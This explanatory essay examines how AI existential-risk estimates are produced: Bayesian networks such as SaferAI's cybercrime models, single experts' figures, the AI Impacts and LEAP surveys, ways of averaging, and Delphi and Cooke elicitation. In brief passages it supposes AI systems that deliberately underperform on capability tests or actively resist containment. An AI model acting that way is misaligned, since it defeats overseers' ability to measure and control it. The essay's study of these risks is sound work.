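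Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by asking experts for the missing rows directly. Meyer describes a 2024 study by McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute that used *conditional trees*, a simplified kind of Bayesian network. Experts identified events that would change their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, then gave the probability of extinction with and without each event. Their initial estimate of extinction risk was 17%. They gave a 54% chance to a warning incident involving power-seeking AI by 2050, and put the probability of extinction at 23.4% if the incident happened and 10.5% if it did not. These numbers are also judgments, but by giving them the experts committed in advance to how they should update.

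### SaferAI's models of cybercrime

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has put far more expert time into filling its networks with numbers, though for much smaller harms than extinction. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the expected economic damage per year:

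damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The networks start from the hardest task that an AI system can solve on either Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Arrows run from the test results to the factors in the formula. The probability of success is broken into steps, such as getting into a computer network and moving through it, so a more capable AI system can make several steps easier at once. The test result is a common cause, like competitive pressure in the earlier example.

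The researchers took their numbers for a world without useful AI help mainly from crime data, case studies and security companies' reports. An expert then reviewed each model. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues reports that, to test this process, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single test with one person.

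No records connect a score on Cybench to the number of successful attacks, so the researchers had to rely on judgment to estimate the effect of AI. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts estimated the effect for only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks against small companies. That model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make up to 50 estimates. For the other eight models, the researchers asked a language model to play the part of five experts.

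In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI help. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. The estimates rose further for a hypothetical system that could solve every task on both tests.

Expected damage fell in the models of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues report that part of the fall came from the ranges the simulated experts gave. For quantities such as damage, the models calculate the mean as

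(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the most likely ransom is $2 million and the range without AI is $1 million to $21 million, which gives a mean of $5 million. If an estimate with AI has the same most likely value but a range of only $1–3 million, the mean falls to $2 million. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original experts, so expected damage could fall even if the most likely value did not change.

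The estimates also depended heavily on whether the experts were human or simulated. On the ransomware model that both groups assessed, the human experts estimated much larger increases in damage, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

The networks also share a limitation with Carlsmith's six numbers. Experts estimated the probability of success at each step of an attack, assuming the previous one had succeeded. Multiplying their answers gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds, but the answers don't show how a failure at one step should change the estimate for another. The cybercrime paper acknowledges that the networks "cannot be used for arbitrary inference". However, SaferAI's simulation takes all the numbers in each run from the same expert, so it preserves any link between an expert's pessimism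 about one factor and their pessimism about the rest, which the Analytica model loses.

These models estimate bounded harm, such as ransomware losses, rather than existential risk. Both papers warn that their method doesn't properly capture rare, extreme losses even within cybercrime. The methodology paper argues that the approach should also work for loss of control over AI, but SaferAI has tested it in depth only on cybercrime. Loss of control has no equivalent baseline because there is no record of how often it happens without AI.

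The predictions about cybercrime could also be checked. One of the models predicts a substantial increase in attacks that both steal and encrypt a victim's data once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. The methodology paper says the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. The cause could still be hard to identify, because AI systems, attackers and defences are all changing at the same time.

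### Priors, missing arrows and missing variables

The example with competitive pressure shows how heavily a network's results can depend on priors when evidence is sparse. Suppose one analyst starts with a 10% probability of pressure and another with 90%, but they agree on everything else. They then learn of independent findings, each three times as likely with pressure as without it. The table gives the resulting probability that misalignment and containment failure both happen.

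| Findings | Analyst who starts at 10% | Analyst who starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 15.8% |
| One | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| Five | 16.9% | 17.5% |

After one finding, the analysts' estimates still differ by a factor of 3.5. After five, they nearly agree, but only because the analysts started with the same conditional probability tables. The findings are evidence of pressure and don't test the table entries of 0.5 for misalignment under pressure and 0.35 for containment failure. If the analysts had disagreed about those entries, no amount of evidence about pressure would have resolved the disagreement.

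Missing arrows can matter as much as priors. The example assumes that competitive pressure is the only connection between the two failures. But a misaligned system might actively resist containment, which calls for an arrow from misalignment to containment failure. The table for containment failure then needs four entries:

| | System misaligned | System aligned |
|---|---|---|
| With competitive pressure | 0.6 | 0.1 |
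| Without it | 0.3 | 0.022 |

With these entries, the probability of containment failure is still 0.35 with pressure, 0.05 without it and 0.2 overall, but the probability of both failures rises from 0.09 to 0.165. An analyst who knew all the figures in the first table except those for both failures together could not tell which network was right without also knowing how often containment fails when the system is misaligned.

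A missing variable can affect many estimates at once. SaferAI assumes in its models that tests measure what an AI system can really do. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues point out that tests may miss some of a system's abilities, either because the testers make too little effort or because the system deliberately underperforms. They expect that including this possibility would influence the results more than any other variable. If nine models each had an independent 10% chance of underestimating the risk, the chance that all nine did so would be one in a billion. If all nine relied on the same test results, the chance could be as high as 10%, because misleading results would affect every model.

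Bayesian networks also have trouble with feedback, because their arrows can't form a loop. If two companies keep cutting safety work in response to each other, the analyst can draw a copy of the network for each year, with arrows from each company's cuts in one year to the other's cuts in the next. The analyst must then fill in new probability tables for every added year or assume that the earlier ones still apply.

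### The review's high rating

Beard and colleagues rated Bayesian networks High / Medium for rigour and High for handling uncertainty before anyone had applied them directly to existential risk. They drew on work in other fields, including a comparison by Khakzad and colleagues that found networks far better than fault trees at dealing with shared causes, and a model of catastrophic flooding in China by Li and colleagues. For floods, records of rainfall and water levels can fill in part of the network's probability tables. The rigour rating seems fair where such records exist, but nobody has comparable information about existential catastrophe, so there the rating describes what a network could do if that information were available.

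The later AI models also use less of the method's advantages than the rating suggests. The Analytica model leaves out dependence between uncertainties about the premises, and SaferAI's networks can't update the probability of one step of an attack based on another. The High rating for uncertainty is easier to defend, since both projects let people give a range for each number. But those ranges don't cover doubt about the diagram, and in the example one extra arrow nearly doubled the result. Analysts could calculate results from several diagrams and weight them, but the weights would also be a matter of judgment.

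Later work supports the Low rating for accessibility, since a single SaferAI model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who understand both AI and cybersecurity. Beard and colleagues were least sure of their Medium rating for utility, because a network that represents the system poorly could give decision-makers false confidence.

One practical argument for the method comes from the Analytica project. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had disagreed for decades about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. A model that focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan, which California then made law. A network could similarly help people who disagree about AI find the table entries on which they differ. They might still not settle those entries, because a superintelligent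 AI system cannot be inspected the way an oil platform can.

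## Individual estimates and expert surveys

Most of the probabilities in these networks came from somebody's judgment. Asking a person directly for the final probability is quicker than building a network, and most of the figures that reach the public come from this method.

### One person's number

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the AI company and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), posted in support of him. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

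Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is his credence in a narrow event, extinction by about 2036. It sets only a lower limit, so his credence could be 11% or 60%. Readers can't tell from the number why he believes it, how firmly he holds it, what he expects governments and companies to do in the meantime, or how dangerous he thinks a sufficiently capable system would be. If he gives a 50% chance that somebody builds such a system by 2036, his estimate implies a risk of more than 20% once it exists, but if he gives a 90% chance, the implied risk could be as low as about 11%.

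A month earlier Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, had given a range of 10–20% on CNN. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as adding that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". That applies to his own range as much as to Hubinger's figure. Gut feelings can still be informative, and a hospital could compare an experienced doctor's hunches with later diagnoses and find that they are usually right. Nobody can do this for hunches about extinction, so Hubinger's estimate is good evidence that a well-informed person is very worried, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk.

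Other people's figures are hard to compare with his. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several and is most useful for noting the assumptions behind them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% but gave no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought such measures had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

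People often call all of these figures "p(doom)", but Scribner points out that some people use the term for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Even one person's estimates can be hard to compare. Neel Nanda's answers to Carlsmith's six premises multiplied to a 9% chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070. In a 2026 interview, he put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. He could have become considerably more worried between the two, even though the figures are similar, because the later one covered only extinction.

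### What averaging can and cannot remove

Collecting many opinions seems an obvious improvement on relying on one. Suppose 100 people guess how many coins are in a jar, and each guess is typically wrong by 200 coins, in either direction. If the errors are independent, the average guess will typically be wrong by only 20, because most of the errors cancel. But if the jar has a false bottom that nobody can see, everyone will guess too high, and averaging won't help with that part of the error. In symbols,

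expected squared error of the average = *b*² + *σ*²/*n*

where *b* is the error that everyone shares, *σ* is the typical size of each person's own error and *n* is the number of people. If the false bottom adds 100 coins to every guess, one person will typically be wrong by about 224 coins, 100 people by 102 and a million people by 100.

In practice people share some influences and not others, and statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation *ρ* between any two people's errors. The number of independent opinions that would be equally informative is

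*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If respondents' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the answers of 1,500 people are about as informative as ten independent ones. AI researchers read many of the same papers and see each other's published estimates, so their errors are probably correlated, though nobody can measure by how much. If the whole field misjudges how hard it is to align AI systems, a larger survey will estimate the field's average view more precisely but won't correct the error.

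*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered a survey question about extinction or similar disempowerment. The models' agreement should not be counted as 241 independent estimates, because developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes articles about earlier surveys of human experts.

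### Three averages of the same answers

Suppose five people put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 23.2%. To get the geometric mean of odds, we convert each probability *p* to odds, multiply the odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back:

odds = *p*/(1 − *p*)

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/*n*)

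combined probability = combined odds/(1 + combined odds)

The combined odds here are about 0.065, or a probability of 6.1%. Changing one person's answer also affects the three averages differently.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 5% | 23.2% | 6.1% |
| Highest answer 99% instead of 90% | 5% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| Lowest answer 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | 5% | 23.2% | 1.6% |

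The 90% answer contributes 18 of the mean's 23.2 percentage points. If the lowest answer fell from one in a thousand to one in a million, the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would drop by almost three quarters. A single answer of exactly 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so survey analysts who use it have to replace zeros with some small number, and the result can depend heavily on which number they choose. The median limits the effect of joke answers and misread questions, but it also ignores how extreme the sincere answers are.

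The right average depends on why people disagree. If each of the five is equally likely to have the correct view of how AI will develop, the mean is the fair betting price, for the same reason as in the six-step example. But all three averages can be wrong if people know different things. Suppose two researchers both start at 10%. Each then learns a different fact that is three times as likely to be true if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, and moves to 25%. Every average of their answers is 25%, but somebody who knew both facts, each separate from the other, would say 50%. If both had learned the same fact, 25% would be correct. Readers of a survey that collects only numbers can't tell which of these cases applies.

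Medians cause another problem when a survey divides the question into steps. In this example, three people estimate the probability of one step, then the probability of a second step given the first.

| | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Ben | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Carla | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 16% |

The medians for the two steps multiply to 4%, but the median for the whole is 16%. If Carla had answered 80% to both, the step medians would multiply to 64% and the median for the whole would still be 16%. Similarly, when superforecasters assessed Carlsmith's premises, their medians multiplied to 0.2%, but their overall median was 1%. The safest procedure is to multiply each person's answers and then combine the results, since that at least preserves what each person believes.

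### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has run the best-known series of surveys on these questions, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. The team received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

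In the main question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording and the 2023 results, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the team ran that round.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
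|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the survey | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance of machines outperforming people at every task | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. In 2024 the team asked three versions of the question, and 51% of the 1,489 people who answered one of them gave at least 10%. If that share had been 49%, the median of the combined answers would have been below 10%, probably at a round number such as 5%. A small change of opinion near the middle can therefore double the median. The two rounds also had different respondents. The rise in the mean seems a better guide to how much opinion changed, though a few very high answers can affect the mean too.

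Different versions of the question had produced different medians before. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents in the 2023 round, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The version with the 51% share must have had a median of at least 10%, while the general question in the same survey had a median of 5%.

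The spread matters more than any of these averages. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the December 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything and that outsiders have no consensus to trust. He is right about the lack of consensus, but the survey still contradicts the common claims that AI researchers generally expect a catastrophe and that almost none of them take the possibility seriously.

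### Who answers

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply. The previous round had a 15% response rate, and a reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened that earlier survey, and would have given lower answers if they had.

The effect depends on how much more likely worried researchers were to reply. If "worried" means giving a probability of at least 10%, then 51% of the people who answered in 2024 were worried.

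| Worried researchers' chance of replying, compared with the rest | Share of everyone invited who are worried |
|---|---|
| The same | 51% |
| 1.1 times as high | 49% |
| Twice as high | 34% |
| Five times as high | 17% |

Even in the second row, the median falls below 10%, so the 10% figure is not a precise measurement of what AI researchers think. But response rates would have to differ a great deal for worried researchers to be a tiny minority.

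Grace's team checked for this kind of bias in 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that differences between those groups skewed the results, but the team could not know how worried the non-respondents were. The survey could also understate concern if researchers who find talk of extinction ridiculous were especially keen to say so.

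Survey results also depend on who is invited. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues it used. Sarma and colleagues point out that such surveys may also over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could make the predicted date of advanced AI earlier, but its effect on the estimated risk is unclear, because someone who expects very capable systems soon might see more danger in them or more ways to prevent it. It is also debatable how far publishing at an AI conference makes someone an expert on extinction, which depends on politics and military affairs as well as machine learning.

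Smaller and less formal samples can be much more skewed. The organisers of a public event about AI risk at Harvard University asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median was in the 40–60% band, whereas researchers in 2023 had given a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and also to changes in the question and more than two years of AI progress.

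The same applies to collections of insiders' statements. The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed 22 current and former employees of leading AI companies and has published 12 of the interviews. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. Irving's 50% and Nanda's "at least 10%" come from these interviews. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary. The interviewees' reasons are useful, but averaging their numbers would not show what AI company employees in general believe.

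### What the question asks

The AI Impacts question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. A respondent who gives extinction 4% and disempowerment without extinction 6% should answer 10%, as should one who gives them 9% and 1%, so readers can't recover either person's probability of extinction from the total. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". This omits disempowerment and makes the result sound worse than it was.

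Deadlines also change when estimates are retold. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, which ends in about 2036. A summary at the top of the L.A. Times article turns this into a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", which would normally mean by about 2030.

Small differences in the wording of a survey question can have surprisingly large effects on the answers, even when the survey reports the wording accurately. In December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the gap. Estimates of existential risk by a given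 date depend on when such systems arrive, so a similar inconsistency may well affect them.

Survey respondents may also think of extinction only because they are asked about it. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that seems nearly certain. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

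Other surveys ask about plausibility instead of probability. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether AI capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% considered this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. These are shares of respondents and can't be converted into a chance of catastrophe, because one respondent might call a 5% risk "very plausible" while another might reserve the phrase for risks above 50%.

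The answer format also affects estimates. Someone who thinks a disaster is about as likely as winning the lottery may enter 1% to mean "very unlikely", although 1% is one chance in a hundred. The team behind the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested this on members of the public. People who gave the probability of extinction as odds of "1 in X" gave answers several orders of magnitude lower than those who gave it as a percentage.

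The odds were not necessarily more accurate, since people may choose a very large X as carelessly as they type 1%. But the experiment suggests that many members of the public have no settled probability of extinction for a survey to measure. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may be less affected.

How much the format matters also depends on which average is used. Suppose 40 of 100 respondents enter 1% but mean one in a million, and the median is 10%. Correcting those 40 answers would leave the median unchanged and lower the mean by only 0.4 percentage points, but it would make the geometric mean of odds 40 times smaller.

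### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of these problems by defining its events more precisely. It surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves, each on a different group of topics, and collects written reasons along with numerical forecasts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

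The expert panel estimated the probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe, using the usual threshold of more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. Panellists gave separate estimates for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Their estimates are reported as medians.

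| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Neither row gives the overall probability of a catastrophe. If the two scenarios are equally likely and the only possibilities, the two estimates together imply a 6% risk by 2100. If rapid progress has only a 10% chance, they imply a 2.8% risk.

The difference between the rows may also overstate how much slowing AI down could reduce the risk. Rapid progress might be more likely when companies are racing and governments have not intervened, and those conditions could themselves add to the danger. In their written reasons, though, both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought that speed itself was harmful because society would have less time to adapt.

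The 10% figure for rapid progress matches the AI Impacts median and the lower limit of Hubinger's estimate, but the three figures refer to different events.

| Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, more than 10% | Human extinction | About 2036 | None stated |
| AI Impacts median, 10% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None stated |
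| LEAP expert median, 10% | Death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |

Hubinger's estimate is by far the most alarming of the three. If AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036, it must have at least that chance of causing each of the other two events, as long as those probabilities are unconditional. LEAP's figure is conditional on rapid progress by 2030, so Hubinger's estimate sets no strict minimum for it. But anyone who shares his estimate and thinks rapid progress adds to the danger would have to put LEAP's probability above 10% too. Someone who accepts either of the other figures could consistently put the chance of extinction by 2036 far below 1%.

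Even surveys with precise definitions can produce different estimates, because their definitions differ. Scribner reproduces a chart from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. LEAP's experts gave at most 1% for the same end date. The higher figure presumably covers disasters much smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity.

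LEAP also asked how likely AI was to cause a smaller disaster by the end of 2050, defined as an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts therefore expected most such events to fall far short of a global catastrophe, for which their medians by 2050 were 1% and 5%. Some panellists thought earlier, smaller disasters would lead governments to introduce protections in time.

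To estimate AI's share of all catastrophic risk, the institute followed the safer procedure described above. It divided each person's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median. The experts' median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Dividing the median probabilities for rapid progress, 10% for AI and 15% for any cause, also gives 67%, but the two methods can give different results for other groups of answers.

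Some of the panel's other forecasts will resolve soon enough to check. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to reach $25 billion under slow AI progress and $31 billion under rapid progress, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. But only the forecast for the scenario that happens can be scored, and AI progress may fit neither scenario.

Even when a survey defines an event precisely, something close to it can happen without counting. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had already released both, so the institute did not count the suspension.

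## Delphi panels and other structured elicitation

In an ordinary survey, experts never see what the others think, so if one of them knows something important, the rest can't use it. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, the same experts answer the questions again after reading one another's reasons. Beard and colleagues argue that researchers on existential risk should use this method much more widely.

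### How a Delphi study works

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual Delphi procedure. In the first round, every expert receives the same briefing and, working alone, gives a probability and a written explanation. A facilitator then removes the names and circulates a summary that shows where the answers agree and why some people gave unusual ones. In the second round, the experts read the summary and either keep their answers or revise them. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the study reaches its planned end. The facilitator then combines the final answers, often by taking the median.

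Anonymity makes it harder for panellists to defer to a famous colleague, and lets them change their minds without anyone seeing them back down. Panellists can see from the summary whether their answers are far from the rest, which may mean they misread the question. The written reasons help the others judge whether an unusual answer is a mistake or reflects something they had missed.

The reasons behind estimates can matter more than the numbers. The two researchers from the discussion of averages had each reached 25% by learning a different fact. Neither would change their estimate if a facilitator circulated only the numbers, but both should move to 50% if they exchanged reasons.

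Structured elicitation is slow. Lorenz and Fritz say a typical three-round study takes three to four months. Several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for a risk assessment, published in 1990, of five American nuclear plants.

### The IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model

*Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) distinguishes two ways to combine many opinions into one. In behavioural aggregation, the experts discuss the question until they agree on an answer. In mathematical aggregation, they answer separately and a formula combines their answers. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) describes the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) as a hybrid of the two.

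SaferAI used IDEA for its cybercrime models. According to Murray and colleagues, each expert first studied the whole risk model alone and wrote down estimates with reasons. The experts then discussed the results with a facilitator, received a summary of the discussion and gave a second set of individual estimates, which the researchers combined with a formula. The experts therefore didn't have to agree. Talking directly can clear up a misunderstanding in minutes that might take a Delphi panel another round. But it gives up some of the protection of anonymity, since a confident speaker can sway the others.

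Roger Cooke's classical model gives some experts more weight than others. The experts answer "seed" questions whose answers the researchers know or can soon find out, as well as the questions of real interest. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) explains that the weights depend on calibration and information. In a common version, an expert gives three numbers for each quantity: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. Then

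weight ∝ calibration × information

and an expert whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight at all.

The table shows where the true answers to ten seed questions might fall for two invented experts.

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
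| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B is overconfident, since six of the ten answers fell outside B's ranges, which should have contained nine. Even if B's information score is three times as high as A's, A receives more than 99% of the weight. This helps explain the complaint in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) that weighting by performance often leaves only a few experts with any influence, and in many cases just one.

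Seed questions also have to test for the biases likely to affect the experts' estimates. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), three neurology consultants answered ten seed questions and estimated five quantities for a planned clinical trial. Two of them had helped write the trial's funding application. Seed questions might reveal that an expert's ranges are generally too narrow, but they would be less likely to reveal that the expert is too optimistic about their own project.

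Beard and colleagues report that Cooke's method has beaten simple averaging in several studies, but they doubt that it suits existential risk, because nobody can test an expert's skill at predicting unprecedented events. They consider using short-term AI milestones as seed questions to test experts. But an expert who predicts next year's AI test scores well may understand how fast AI is improving and still know little about whether governments could contain a dangerous system.

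The choice of seed questions could determine the result. Suppose an engineer puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20% and a historian puts it at 1%. If the engineer gets 90% of the weight based on questions about AI test scores, the combined estimate is 18.1%. If the historian gets 90% based on questions about arms races and treaties, the combined estimate is 2.9%. Both sets of questions seem relevant, and we have no past AI catastrophes we could use to test which set predicts better.

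### A Delphi study of 272 experts

The 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm that Scribner reproduced comes from a large Delphi study of AI risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others joined through a public form or professional networks. Nearly half the panel worked at universities, and only nine said they worked at a leading AI company.

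The panel considered 24 risks, ranging from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts estimated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 to 163 people assessed each one. This is a crude form of self-weighting, which *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* warns against because overconfident people overrate their own expertise. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists may be especially worried about their own field, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

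The first round took place in September 2025 and the others in October and November. Between rounds, participants saw anonymous comments, summaries of those comments and charts of the group's answers. Of the participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, respondents divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to September 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, of which these are the easiest to compare.

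| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | More than $100 billion |

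The top level therefore starts far below existential catastrophe. One million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, whereas the usual threshold for a global catastrophe is 10%. The financial threshold is lower still, since by Carlsmith's comparison the damage from Hurricane Katrina would exceed it. A total surveillance state, for example, could also qualify without deaths or financial losses.

Participants answered once assuming "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce them. These are the mean probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030 for six of the risks.

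| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | at least 5% |

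Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%. With pragmatic measures, five remained above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more.

Readers can't add these probabilities. If 18 separate risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If they were different descriptions of the same catastrophe, the chance would be 10%. Some of the risks clearly overlap, since an AI system that helps terrorists make a pathogen could belong to either of the first two rows. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe.

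The figures also don't give a probability of extinction, because the top level combines extinction with much smaller disasters. The paper notes that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The highest of these is about one-sixtieth of 21.5%. The tournaments also had different participants, so the difference in threshold may not explain the whole gap.

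The answer format may have raised the lowest estimates. When people divide points among boxes, they tend to put at least a few in every box, including those they think very unlikely. That might be one reason even the least worrying of the 24 risks got 5%. This tendency can't fully explain the results, because an even spread would give an average severity of 3 on the five-point scale, and the five most severe risks averaged about 3.5 under business as usual.

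The experts also had to judge how much the assumed measures would reduce each risk. Their estimate of the risk from dangerous capabilities fell by almost half when they assumed the measures were in place. The survey did not specify the measures, so one expert might have imagined stricter testing by companies and another an international agreement. Risks with higher starting probabilities fell by more percentage points, but they also had more room to fall. The study gives good evidence that the panel expected practical measures to help, but much weaker evidence about which measures would help or by how much.

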